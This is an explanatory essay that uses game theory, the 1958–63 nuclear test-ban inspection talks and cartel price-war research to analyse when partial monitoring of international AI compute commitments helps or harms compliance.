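# When partial monitoring of AI compute commitments makes cooperation worse

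## Compute commitments, monitoring, and what counts as worse

A compute commitment is a promise by a state or a company to limit, declare or pause its use of computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence. Monitoring is whatever the other parties do to find out whether the promise is being kept. It is likely to be partial, because nobody can watch every chip. Partial monitoring covers only some sites, inputs or periods, or catches a violation only some of the time. Under certain conditions, an intermediate amount of monitoring leads to less compliance, or a worse outcome overall, than either no monitoring or complete monitoring would.

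The simplest commitment is a cap, which forbids any training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a set number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A milder commitment allows large runs but requires developers to declare them. Under a mutual pause, both sides stop large runs for a time. A monitor has to estimate the size of runs to enforce a cap, and find unreported runs to enforce a declaration rule. Under a pause, any large run is a violation, so the evidence is easier to interpret, but a cheater also gains more because its rival has stopped its own large runs.

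### Why monitors look at compute

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues for monitoring compute because chips are easier to track than code or data. A thief can copy code and data without removing the originals, but chips are physical, draw a lot of power, and sit in large numbers in buildings that are hard to hide. Training the most capable models takes huge amounts of compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Outsiders can count chips, measure their speed, and withhold them, while nobody can withhold an algorithm once it has spread. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the consent of relatively few players. Inspecting finished models can't replace monitoring compute, since current methods for interpreting models cannot reliably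 prove much about them to another party.

A monitor might check how many AI chips a party is using, where they are and how much energy they consume. It might also check whether a declared run followed its declared plan. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one arrangement in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the company that rents out the chips confirms the notice before granting access. Advance notice matters because a warning that arrives after the model exists may come too late to act on.

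All of this monitoring has gaps. Developers can rent chips in another jurisdiction, and smugglers can divert chips before inspectors count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers exempting data centres too small for a large training run, but notes that progress in distributed training may let a developer combine many small clusters into one big one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared clusters with inspections, suppliers' records and satellite images, among other techniques. Experts disagree about how far these gaps can be closed. The UN board reports that their estimates for building checks into the chips themselves range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

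### Where things stand in December 2026

No international agreement in force appears to limit training compute. The United States and China, whose consent would matter most, have agreed on smaller things. After a summit in September 2026, they said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Those restrictions limit compute, but the United States imposes them on China without a promise from either side.

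A negotiated limit looks distant. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that even the executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable US–China limit may not be achievable. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), but the United States and China did not. The developers that signed promise to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training. This commits them to being able to stop, but it does not cap compute or carry a penalty.

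The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Trump and the heads of leading AI companies, is the clearest example of a promise without a stated penalty. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). None of the reported steps limits compute. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its single page includes no penalty for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International,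 2026). The congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' own leaders. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, answered that security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after the harm has occurred.

Khanna asked who receives the warning, and the advocates asked whether anyone can still respond when it comes. A simple game can model both questions.

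### The basic game and the deterrence threshold

Two parties have each promised to hold back, and each can keep the promise or secretly break it. If both keep it, each gets the cooperation payoff, C. If one cheats and succeeds before the other can respond (a breakout), the cheater gets T and the other gets S. If both race, each gets R. The payoffs are ordered T > C > R > S. The values used here come from a model of a monitored pause between two AI powers: C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6.

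| Payoffs without monitoring (first party, second party) | Second party keeps | Second party cheats |
|---|---|---|
| First party keeps | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| First party cheats | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is the prisoner's dilemma. Cheating gives a higher payoff whether the other side complies (3.2 versus 2.5) or cheats (1.0 versus 0.6). Both parties therefore race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both complied.

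Now let a monitor catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the other side to respond by resuming the race. The detection probability d counts only alarms that arrive inside this response window; a discovery after the breakout is worth nothing here. A caught cheat gets R and an uncaught one gets T, so against a rival who keeps the promise, cheating yields on average

(1 − d)T + dR.

Keeping the promise yields C. It is the better choice when C ≥ (1 − d)T + dR, which rearranges to

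d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. The numerator is what a successful cheater gains over cooperation, and the denominator is what a cheater loses by getting caught. With the payoffs above, the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. So a monitor that misses two violations in three can still deter cheating, provided that discovery brings back the race.

The result depends heavily on the proviso. If a caught cheat gets a payoff P instead of R, the threshold becomes (T − C)/(T − P). If the other side responds weakly and the cheat gets 2.0, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.58. If the cheat gets 2.5, the same as for cooperating, the threshold is 1, and above that payoff no amount of detection deters anyone. Read as a game of this kind, the White House accord has a P near the high end of this range, because it provides for auditors but on paper a company loses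 nothing when they find a fault. Lost customers or new legislation might still lower P in practice.

Clearing the threshold makes compliance possible without guaranteeing it. A party that expects its rival to cheat gets dR + (1 − d)S by keeping its own promise, which is less than R for any d below 1, so it will race too. Mutual racing therefore remains a second stable outcome. Better detection lowers the trust that cooperation needs. At d = 0.4, a party should keep its promise only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same, compared with 33% at d = 0.5.

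### Missed violations and false alarms

A monitor misses a violation with probability 1 − d. When a party has kept its commitment, the monitor still raises an alarm with probability f, the false-alarm rate.

Monitoring compute can easily produce both missed violations and false alarms. A developer who trains across many small or rented clusters may never trigger an alarm. An agreement would probably ban large training runs but let data centres keep serving customers, and a busy, legal data centre could look like a forbidden run because a power meter records how much energy the chips use but not what they compute.

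False alarms raise the deterrence threshold, because they spoil the reward for good behaviour. If every alarm about a party brings back the race, an honest party gets (1 − f)C + fR instead of C, and the condition for compliance becomes

d ≥ [(T − C) + f(C − R)]/(T − R).

At f = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.39, and at f = 0.2 it is about 0.45. Suppose an inspectorate starts with d = 0.35 and no false alarms, which is just enough to deter cheating. It then starts treating weaker evidence as proof, which raises detection to 0.42 but also means that one honest party in five sets off an alarm. The inspectorate now catches a larger share of cheats, but its detection rate is below the new threshold of 0.45, so parties no longer have enough incentive to comply.

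### Less compliance or lower welfare

"Worse" can mean that the parties keep the commitment less often, or that they end up with less in total after subtracting what they lose to monitoring, punishment and risk. Monitoring can make things worse in one sense without making them worse in the other. The inspectorate above made things worse in the first sense.

If one party keeps trusting a rival that cheats, the pair collects T + S, or 3.8, without monitoring. When d rises to 0.3, just below the threshold, the rival still cheats, but three times in ten the cheating is discovered and starts a race worth only 2.0 to the pair. The pair's average total falls to 3.26, although the trusting party's share rises slightly, from 0.6 to 0.72. The total falls only if T + S exceeds 2R and the victim keeps trusting. If both parties know that d is too low and race from the start, free monitoring changes nothing.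 The total also excludes everyone else, for whom a one-sided breakout might be very bad.

Strict monitoring could also achieve perfect compliance and still leave welfare lower than in an open race. Monitoring strict enough to secure compliance may force a party to pay for inspectors and reveal secrets. The UN board calls the second problem the "transparency-security tradeoff" and finds it most acute where basic facts, such as a site's location or capacity, could leak other strategic information. In the game, a party does better with no agreement once monitoring lowers its payoff by more than C − R, or 1.5.

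The claim that partial monitoring is worse can mean worse than full monitoring or worse than none. The first is usually unsurprising, and the natural response is to extend the monitoring if the parties can afford to. The second is much stronger, because it implies that a government should refuse a modest inspection scheme even when the scheme is cheap and on offer. People often use evidence for the weaker claim to support the stronger one. But a partial scheme can fall well short of full monitoring and still be a large improvement on none. For example, at d = 0.4 and f = 0.1, an honest party facing an honest rival gets 2.35 before costs if only its own conduct can set off alarms, compared with 2.5 under perfect monitoring and 1.0 in a race.

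### Why free information cannot hurt a party that decides alone

Free information cannot lower the expected payoff of someone who decides alone, because that person can always ignore it. This is a special case of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it by adding random noise to the other. Blackwell showed that a person who maximizes expected payoff never does worse with the original signal than with the garbled one, whatever the person's goals and prior beliefs. Having no signal is the extreme case of garbling, so the theorem also covers the choice between free information and none.

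In one example from the game, a state believes there is an even chance that its rival is cheating, and nothing the state does will change the rival's conduct. Waiting gives it 2.5 if the rival is honest and 0.6 if not, an average of 1.55. Resuming the race gives it 1.0 either way, so it waits. If the state gets a free monitor with d = 0.6 and f = 0.1, waiting after an alarm is worth only about 0.87, so it resumes the race after an alarm and waits otherwise. Its average payoff rises to about 1.60. With a much worse monitor, where f = 0.5, an alarm is such weak evidence of cheating that the state does best to wait even after one. Its average payoff is then 1.55, so it is no worse off than with no monitor.

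The proof needs the information to be free and the rest of the world to stay put. If partial monitoring does harm, then, either it costs something or the parties react to it. (The inspectorate that lowered its standard of proof is no counterexample. It raised more alarms without getting strictly better information, and the damage came from the automatic return to racing.)

It is easy to underrate how much a country's reaction to monitoring can weaken it. Suppose that inspectors cover 60% of a country's chips and have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run on them. If the run is placed at random, the detection probability d is 0.54, well above the threshold of 0.32. But a country that plans to cheat and knows which sites the inspectors visit will use the other 40% of its chips, where d is zero.

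## Inspection quotas under a nuclear test ban

The United States and Britain had to worry about this kind of evasion between 1958 and 1963, when they tried to agree with the Soviet Union on a ban on all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Soviet planners would have known how many visits foreign inspectors could make each year, and could have timed a secret test accordingly. By early 1963 both sides had agreed to visits in principle but were arguing about the number. They never settled it, and the treaty they signed that August does not cover underground tests.

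### Three visits a year or seven

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a 1958 conference in Geneva at which experts from both sides concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Detecting a tremor was easier than establishing its cause, because an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. When the instruments left the cause in doubt, the Western governments wanted to send a team to the site.

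The Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko argued in January 1963 that national instruments were enough, since the Americans had registered every Soviet test. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, objected that the Soviet underground explosion the West had detected was about 50 kilotons, while the talks were about explosions below five or even two kilotons. British scientists could not positively identify every event even above seismic magnitude 4.0.

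For years the standard American demand was 20 inspections a year. The figure came from the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events annually. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". At the end of 1962 Khrushchev was again open to two or three. The Americans lowered their demand to between eight and ten in January 1963 and to seven in February. Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on how an inspection would work.

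None of these figures followed from seismology alone. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls the figures of three and seven political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The Soviet negotiator Tsarapkin said that two or three visits fully met the American wish for a deterrent, and that his government objected in principle to even one. Khrushchev hated the idea of inspectors on Soviet soil. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some reason for suspicion, because Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers.

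The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to Khrushchev to complain of an impasse (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963). Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of visits and leave the procedures for later, but the Western leaders would not fix the number until they knew what an inspector could do on arrival.

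In July Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The three governments signed the treaty 21 days after their talks opened in Moscow, according to ADST (2016), which compiles interviews with diplomats. It bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. The negotiators agreed on it quickly because, as Daley points out, they had dropped the one category of test that required intrusive verification.

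The result was good for public health, since it ended atmospheric testing by the nuclear superpowers. But it also made underground testing routine, which helped both countries keep developing weapons. Some American officials had thought a weak inspection scheme was worth having. Christian Herter, one of Eisenhower's secretaries of state, would have accepted an "imperfect" system that still discouraged cheating, while conservative senators insisted on an ironclad one. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the United States ran a greater risk without a ban than with one.

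Years of argument over how much on-site inspection was enough ended in a treaty that required none. The gap between three and seven inspections may not explain this outcome. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, saw no evidence that the Soviet Union would accept five or six, and he wasn't sure that it wanted a ban at all.

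### A game with a fixed number of inspections

In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum written during the talks, Dresher (1962) studied how an inspector should use a fixed number of visits. One of his examples is seismic events under a test ban. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) restates and extends the model.

The game lasts n periods, and the inspector can make at most m inspections. The other party may violate the agreement at most once, in a period of its choice. It can count the inspections, so it always knows how many are left. An inspection in the same period as the violation always catches it and ends the game. The inspector gets +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one, and 0 if the other party complies throughout. The other party's payoffs are the reverse.

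Write v(n, m) for the inspector's average payoff when both sides play as well as they can. Two cases are easy. With no inspections left, the other party violates safely, so v(n, 0) = −1. With an inspection for every remaining period, it complies, so v(n, n) = 0. In between, both sides face this choice in the current period:

| Inspector's payoff | Other party complies now | Other party violates now |
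|---|---|---|
| Inspects now | v(n−1, m−1) | +1 |
| Does not inspect now | v(n−1, m) | −1 |

Neither side can afford to be predictable. If the inspector were sure to visit, the other party would wait, and if the inspector were sure to stay away, it would violate. The inspector therefore visits with a probability p that makes violating now and waiting equally attractive. Violating now gives the inspector p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Waiting gives p·v(n−1, m−1) + (1 − p)·v(n−1, m). Setting the two equal and eliminating p gives the recursion:

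v(n, m) = [v(n−1, m−1) + v(n−1, m)] / [v(n−1, m) + 2 − v(n−1, m−1)].

For two periods and one inspection, this is (−1 + 0)/(0 + 2 + 1), or −1/3. That number feeds into the three-period game:

- v(3, 1) = (−1 − 1/3)/(−1/3 + 2 + 1) = −1/2
- v(3, 2) = (−1/3 + 0)/(0 + 2 + 1/3) = −1/7

Following both sides' best strategies through all three periods also gives the chance of each outcome.

| Inspections in three periods | Value to inspector | Complies throughout | Violates, caught | Violates, escapes |
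|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | −1/2 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | −1/7 | 65.3% | 10.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each extra inspection helps, whether one looks at compliance or at the inspector's payoff. This holds for any number of periods, so the basic game contains no harmful middle range. (The number of catches is a poor guide to how well the scheme works. It falls when the second inspection is added, because fewer parties try to cheat.)

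A single inspection deters cheating mainly while it is unused, because the other party can cheat without risk afterwards. An inspector with one visit and three periods should use it in the first period with probability 1/4 and, if it is still unused, in the second with probability 1/3. That leaves an even chance that the visit is available for the last period. Kennedy and Macmillan's letter raised the idea of a quota covering several years, which would have given inspectors more freedom to save visits for later.

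With these payoffs, von Stengel's general formula gives the value directly for n tremors and m inspections. It is minus the number of ways to choose m items from n − 1, divided by the number of ways to choose m or fewer items from n. If there are 100 ambiguous tremors a year, the value is about −0.94 with three inspections, −0.86 with seven and −0.61 with twenty. A government that wanted a single secret test would have had little to fear from either of the quotas proposed in 1963.

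The difference matters more for a government that wants a series of tests. Suppose it hides ten tests among 100 ambiguous events, and inspectors choose events at random and recognize a test when they visit one. Three inspections would find at least one test 27% of the time, and seven would do so 53% of the time. If the deterrence threshold lies between those figures, seven inspections deter the series and three do not. Otherwise, either both quotas deter the series or neither does. Real inspectors would have visited the most suspicious events first, which should have raised the chance of detection under both quotas.

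### When inspecting has a price

Dresher's model leaves out the money and goodwill that a real inspection uses up, which may lead an inspector to decide against a visit. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argued that this changes the effect of penalties. When both sides are choosing strategically and neither has a single best move, a heavier penalty leads inspectors to inspect less often, and violations stay as frequent as before. He thought analysts miss this because they treat a rational opponent as if its behavior didn't depend on what the other side does.

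*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes a simple inspection game. The inspector loses 5 points by inspecting and gains 10 for catching a violation, so inspecting raises the inspector's expected score only if the chance of a violation is above 1/2. The other player gains 5 points by violating but loses 6 if inspected, so violating raises that player's expected score only if the chance of inspection is below 5/6.

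If violations were rarer than one in two, the inspector would stop looking, and violations would then rise. If they were more common, the inspector would always look, and they would fall. The only stable combination is a violation rate of 50% and an inspection rate of 83%. Raising the penalty from 6 to 25 lowers the inspection rate to 20%, and the violation rate stays at 50%. In general:

- violation rate = cost of an inspection / reward for a catch
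- inspection rate = gain from a violation / penalty

Inspectors look just often enough to leave the other side indifferent between complying and cheating. This inspection rate is another form of the deterrence threshold, and with the payoffs of the monitored pause it settles at 0.32.

Cheaper inspections do reduce violations in this model. If a visit cost 2 points instead of 5, the violation rate would fall from 50% to 20%. Less reliable inspections have the opposite effect. Suppose the penalty is 25 and visits miss one violation in five. The violation rate then rises from 50% to 62.5%, because below that rate a visit isn't worth making. Visits rise from 20% to 25%, which keeps the chance of getting caught at 20%. For a compute inspectorate, better instruments might therefore reduce violations more than larger fines would.

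This result may not hold if the game is repeated. *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) debates whether one-shot games between two players are enough. Bianco argued for a repeated game instead, and arms inspection looks more like one. An inspector who expects to face the same country next year has a reason to keep visiting even when the visits find nothing.

The laboratory evidence is also mixed. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play a game in which potential thieves could steal from each other and inspectors could pay to check on them. Each person made 15 decisions under a low penalty and 15 under a high one. Inspectors checked less often when the penalty was high, as Tsebelis predicted, although the drop was smaller than his theory implies. But theft fell too, and Rauhut and Junker estimated that the penalty affected theft more strongly than inspection. They concluded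 that penalties deter because people are not perfectly strategic. A government that employs analysts to study its rival might behave more as the theory predicts than these players did.

*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) found that inspectors responded in the opposite way. In its experiment with 675 people, one player could take money meant for a charity, and another, the enforcer, paid for a chance of detecting the theft. When a player had deliberately chosen the sanction, enforcers chose higher detection rates for higher sanctions. The experiment isn't a clean test of Tsebelis's game, because the enforcers were protecting a charity they may have cared about. Together, though, the two experiments make it hard to believe that penalties never matter.

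### Announcing the odds

An inspector can avoid much of this problem by announcing how often it will inspect and keeping to that rate. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noticed that only the inspector can make such an announcement. The inspected party has promised to comply, so it can't openly threaten to break its word. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this inspector leadership and argue that it applies naturally to inspection.

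It matters most when a caught violation is bad for both sides. An inspector would usually prefer compliance to catching a violation, because catching one means that the agreement has failed. Suppose again that there are three periods and one inspection. The inspector loses 0.5 if a violation is caught and 1 if it is not, while the violator loses 1 if caught and gains 1 if not.

Without an announcement, the other party complies throughout only 10% of the time, and the inspector's average payoff is −0.8. The inspector can instead announce the same odds of inspecting, 1/4 in the first period and 1/3 in the second, and use a public randomizing device to decide whether to inspect. Von Stengel shows that the other party then complies as long as the inspection remains unused. It cheats only if the inspection takes place in the first or second period, which happens half the time. Full compliance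 rises to 50% and the inspector's average payoff to −0.5, with no more inspections than before. The other party's average payoff is the same either way.

Commitment improves the outcome because it prevents the inspector from skipping inspections. An inspector who sees only compliance would rather not inspect, and the other party knows this. Without a commitment, some cheating therefore has to remain in equilibrium to give the inspector a reason to inspect. A binding commitment makes that cheating unnecessary. At exactly these odds of inspection, the other party is indifferent between complying and cheating, so a cautious inspector would inspect slightly more often.

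The 1963 quotas did not include this kind of commitment. They would have capped the number of visits, but each side would still have had to decide after each tremor whether a visit was worth a dispute. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead specify an overall inspection frequency and use a public device to draw the dates. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) apply the same principle to inspections that can raise false alarms. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, the other side will comply if the inspector tells it the procedures in advance.

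An inspector who secretly raises the chance of detection may gain little deterrence. In the experiment by Friehe and colleagues, potential thieves knew the sanction but not the chance of detection. Their guesses about that chance were essentially the same at every sanction level, even where enforcers were watching more closely, so they could not respond to the extra scrutiny.

### Concentrating inspections

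An inspectorate with too few inspections to deter everyone may do better to concentrate them on some of the parties and leave the rest uninspected. *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) illustrates this with tax returns. Everyone can gain $100 by making a false claim, and the penalty if caught is $1,000. If the tax office audits 6% of returns at random, the expected penalty is only $60 and everybody cheats. If it announces that it will audit only people whose names begin with A to M, and will audit 12% of them, the expected penalty for that half of the population is $120 and they stop cheating. The other half still cheats, but the tax office has deterred half the population with the same number of audits.

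The same arithmetic works for data centres. Suppose that 100 independent companies run one data centre each, and that inspectors can make 16 visits during the period in which a forbidden training run would take place. Suppose also that a visit always finds a run if there is one. If the inspectors choose at random from all 100 sites, each company has a 16% chance of getting caught. The threshold for deterrence is 32%, so no company is deterred. If the inspectors instead name 50 sites in advance and choose the 16 at random from those, each of the 50 companies has a 32% chance of getting caught, which is just enough to deter it. The other 50 face no risk, but they would also have cheated if the inspectors had chosen from all 100 sites.

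In this example, thinly spread monitoring can be worse than none. If an inspectorate spreads its visits evenly across the 100 companies, the first 31 cost money and expose secrets at the sites visited without changing anyone's behaviour. The 32nd then deters all 100 companies at once. An inspectorate that adds visits gradually might therefore conclude, before reaching 32, that inspection doesn't work. If it concentrates its visits instead, each one deters about three companies from the start.

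This advantage depends on several conditions:

- **Similar temptation.** The example gives every company the same gain from cheating. If most companies are only slightly tempted and few are strongly tempted, even a low inspection rate deters many of them, and an even spread can be best.
- **A limited budget.** Lando and Shavell show that concentration has no advantage if an inspectorate can buy more inspections at a constant price. If it is worth deterring 50 companies at that price, it is worth deterring all 100.
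- **The way effort turns into detection.** *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses two inspected parties, with the International Atomic Energy Agency in mind. If doubling the effort at one place more than doubles the chance of detection, inspectors should concentrate on one party chosen at random. If extra effort brings diminishing returns, they should divide it.
- **No easy escape.** The companies outside the named group must not be able to take over the cheating of those inside it.

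Preventing escape to uninspected sites is the most serious problem for an agreement between states. Suppose that one government controls all 100 data centres and wants to make a single forbidden run. Like the country that cheats on its uninspected chips, it will use one of the 50 unnamed sites, so naming sites cuts the detection probability from 0.16 to zero. No other division of the 16 visits can raise the probability above 0.16. The visits average 0.16 per site, so at least one site has a 0.16 or lower chance of being inspected, and a government that knows the plan will choose it. The inspectors do best to give every site the same chance, and they need 32 visits to reach the threshold.

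Friehe and Miceli (2014), in *Focusing Law Enforcement When Offenders Can Choose Location*, study the cases in between, where offenders can move but with some difficulty. They find that the argument for concentrating enforcement tends to weaken as moving gets easier. When moving is easy, concentrating enforcement makes sense only if a violation does more harm in one place than in another. A government that can shift a training job between its own data centres is close to this situation. Inspectors might still watch its largest sites more closely, since the largest forbidden runs could take place there.

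The government's position is weaker if the run is too large for one site. Suppose the run needs three sites at once and inspectors choose 16 of the 100 sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one of the three is 1 − (84 × 83 × 82)/(100 × 99 × 98), or 0.41, which is above the threshold. If the run needs only two sites, the chance is 0.30, slightly below the threshold. The inspectors can therefore gain the benefit of commitment by announcing how many visits they will make, but they must keep the choice of sites secret until they arrive.

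Wiesner found a way in 1963 to restrict where inspectors went without giving the Soviet Union a safe place to cheat. About 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and 35% in Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He proposed accepting Khrushchev's offer of three inspections anywhere in the country and adding either two limited to the Kuriles or three limited to the Kuriles and southern Kamchatka. He thought these packages would deter cheating about as well as unrestricted quotas of five and six, respectively.

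The arithmetic supports Wiesner. If inspectors spread five visits in proportion to earthquakes, 1.9 would go to the Kuriles on average, so reserving two for the islands hardly constrains them. With six visits, 4.4 would go to the Kuriles and Kamchatka, more than the three he wanted to reserve. Inspectors could still sample suspicious tremors at about the same rate everywhere, and a cheater would gain nothing by testing elsewhere. On 19 June Wiesner sent a longer version to Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation in Moscow the next month. The treaty negotiated there needed no inspections.

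## Price wars among cartel members who cannot see cheating

An inspector in Dresher's game who visits in the right period always catches the violation and never accuses an innocent party. The members of a cartel, firms that agree to restrict output so that prices stay high, rarely have evidence that good. Each firm can profit by secretly selling more than its share. The others see only that the market price has dropped, which also happens when demand is weak. Because the firms deal with each other week after week, they can make a cheat pay later, but they may also punish one another for bad luck. (Customers would prefer the cartel to fail. Cooperation here means only that the members keep their agreement.)

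### A low price with two explanations

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that price wars can help hold a cartel together. Economists had previously read them as a sign that the cartel had broken down. In Green and Porter's model, each firm knows its own output but not the others', and the price moves with random changes in demand that no firm observes. The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces its share of the restricted output. When the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume cooperating.

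A firm that sells slightly more than its share earns more today but makes the price slightly more likely to fall below the trigger. If the agreed output balances these two effects, no firm gains by selling extra, so nobody cheats. Demand still sometimes falls on its own and sets off a price war. Every firm can work out that the others complied, but they all join the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, selling extra would carry no risk and the agreement would collapse.

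Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices. In each week that every member complies, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger and starting a ten-week price war. The periods between wars therefore last 40 weeks on average. The members have about one war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars, even though no one has cheated.

Another assumption of the model is that the firms cannot tell who is responsible for a low price, so they cannot punish one member alone. A compute inspectorate would usually know whose data centre had set off an alarm, so the other members could penalise that member alone, which would do less harm than a general breakdown of the agreement.

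### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

The best-known test of this theory uses the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The cartel was legal because the United States did not yet have a federal antitrust law. It set official rates and gave each company a share of the traffic. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) tested whether its weekly prices and shipments from 1880 to 1886 showed switches between cooperation and competition, or whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain them. Porter rejected the explanation without switches.

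Sources disagree about how often the railroads were in a price war. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh's *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (2013), press reports from the time imply that the cartel held in 203 of 328 weeks, while Porter, who distrusted those reports, estimated 246. By either count, the cartel held throughout 1880 and broke down repeatedly in 1881, 1884 and 1885. When Mariuzzo and Walsh reran Porter's analysis, rates were about 45% higher in cooperative weeks when they used the press reports to identify those weeks, and 87% higher when they used the estimated periods. The 87% figure probably overstates the support for the theory, because the estimation identifies cooperative weeks partly by their high prices.

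Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, examined why prices switched and found some support for Green and Porter. Unexpected changes in demand set off price wars, but Ellison found little evidence that any of four possible signs of cheating did, such as one railroad carrying an unusually large share of the grain. Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar conclusion using grain prices, finding that wars tended to follow weeks in which the New York price differed from what traders had expected.

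This is consistent with railroads punishing one another for bad luck, but it doesn't prove that the threat of a price war stopped them from cheating. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed many cartels and found that price wars often grew out of bargaining over how to divide the profits after conditions changed. They also found that successful cartels preferred to invest in monitoring, such as a joint sales agency or regular reports to a third party, because price wars are expensive. A treaty that collapses after an ambiguous alarm could likewise be collapsing for some other reason.

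### What a false alarm costs

The same logic can be used to calculate how much false alarms reduce payoffs in the basic two-party game. Suppose the parties play it repeatedly and any alarm ends cooperation permanently. Payoffs are measured relative to the race payoff R, so racing is worth 0. Keeping the promise is then worth c = C − R = 1.5 per round, and cheating on a rival who keeps it is worth t = T − R = 2.2. Each party values a payoff in the next round at δ = 0.9 times the same payoff now.

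Let V be the average value per round of an agreement that both parties keep, and let f be the chance that any alarm goes off in a round in which both comply. This round contributes (1 − δ)c to the average. With probability 1 − f there is no alarm and the parties start the next round in the same position. Otherwise they race forever and get 0. So

V = (1 − δ)c + δ(1 − f)V,

which rearranges to

V = (1 − δ)c / [1 − δ(1 − f)].

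A party that cheats once gains t − c in this round. It also raises the chance of an alarm from f to d, and an alarm costs it the whole future value of the agreement. Cheating doesn't pay when

(1 − δ)(t − c) ≤ δ(d − f)V.

False alarms affect this condition in two ways. They narrow the gap between what an honest party and a cheat can expect, and they lower V, so a cheat has less to lose.

| False-alarm rate per round (f) | Average rounds until a false alarm | Value of the agreement (V) | Lowest d that deters cheating |
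|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.05 per round destroys almost a third of the agreement's value. At false-alarm rates up to 0.10, the detection probabilities in the last column are well below the one-shot threshold of 0.32, because a party caught cheating loses all future cooperation. That reasoning applies only if there is future cooperation to lose. If one undetected training run could settle the contest, the relevant threshold is closer to 0.32.

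Extra coverage can make the problem worse. Suppose inspectors monitor one data centre with a false-alarm rate of 5% per round, then extend the same monitoring to twenty data centres whose false alarms are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64% per round. If any alarm still ends the agreement, V falls from 1.03 to 0.22, and only a detection probability above 0.99 would deter cheating. Wider coverage therefore needs either a higher standard of proof at each site or a milder response to alarms.

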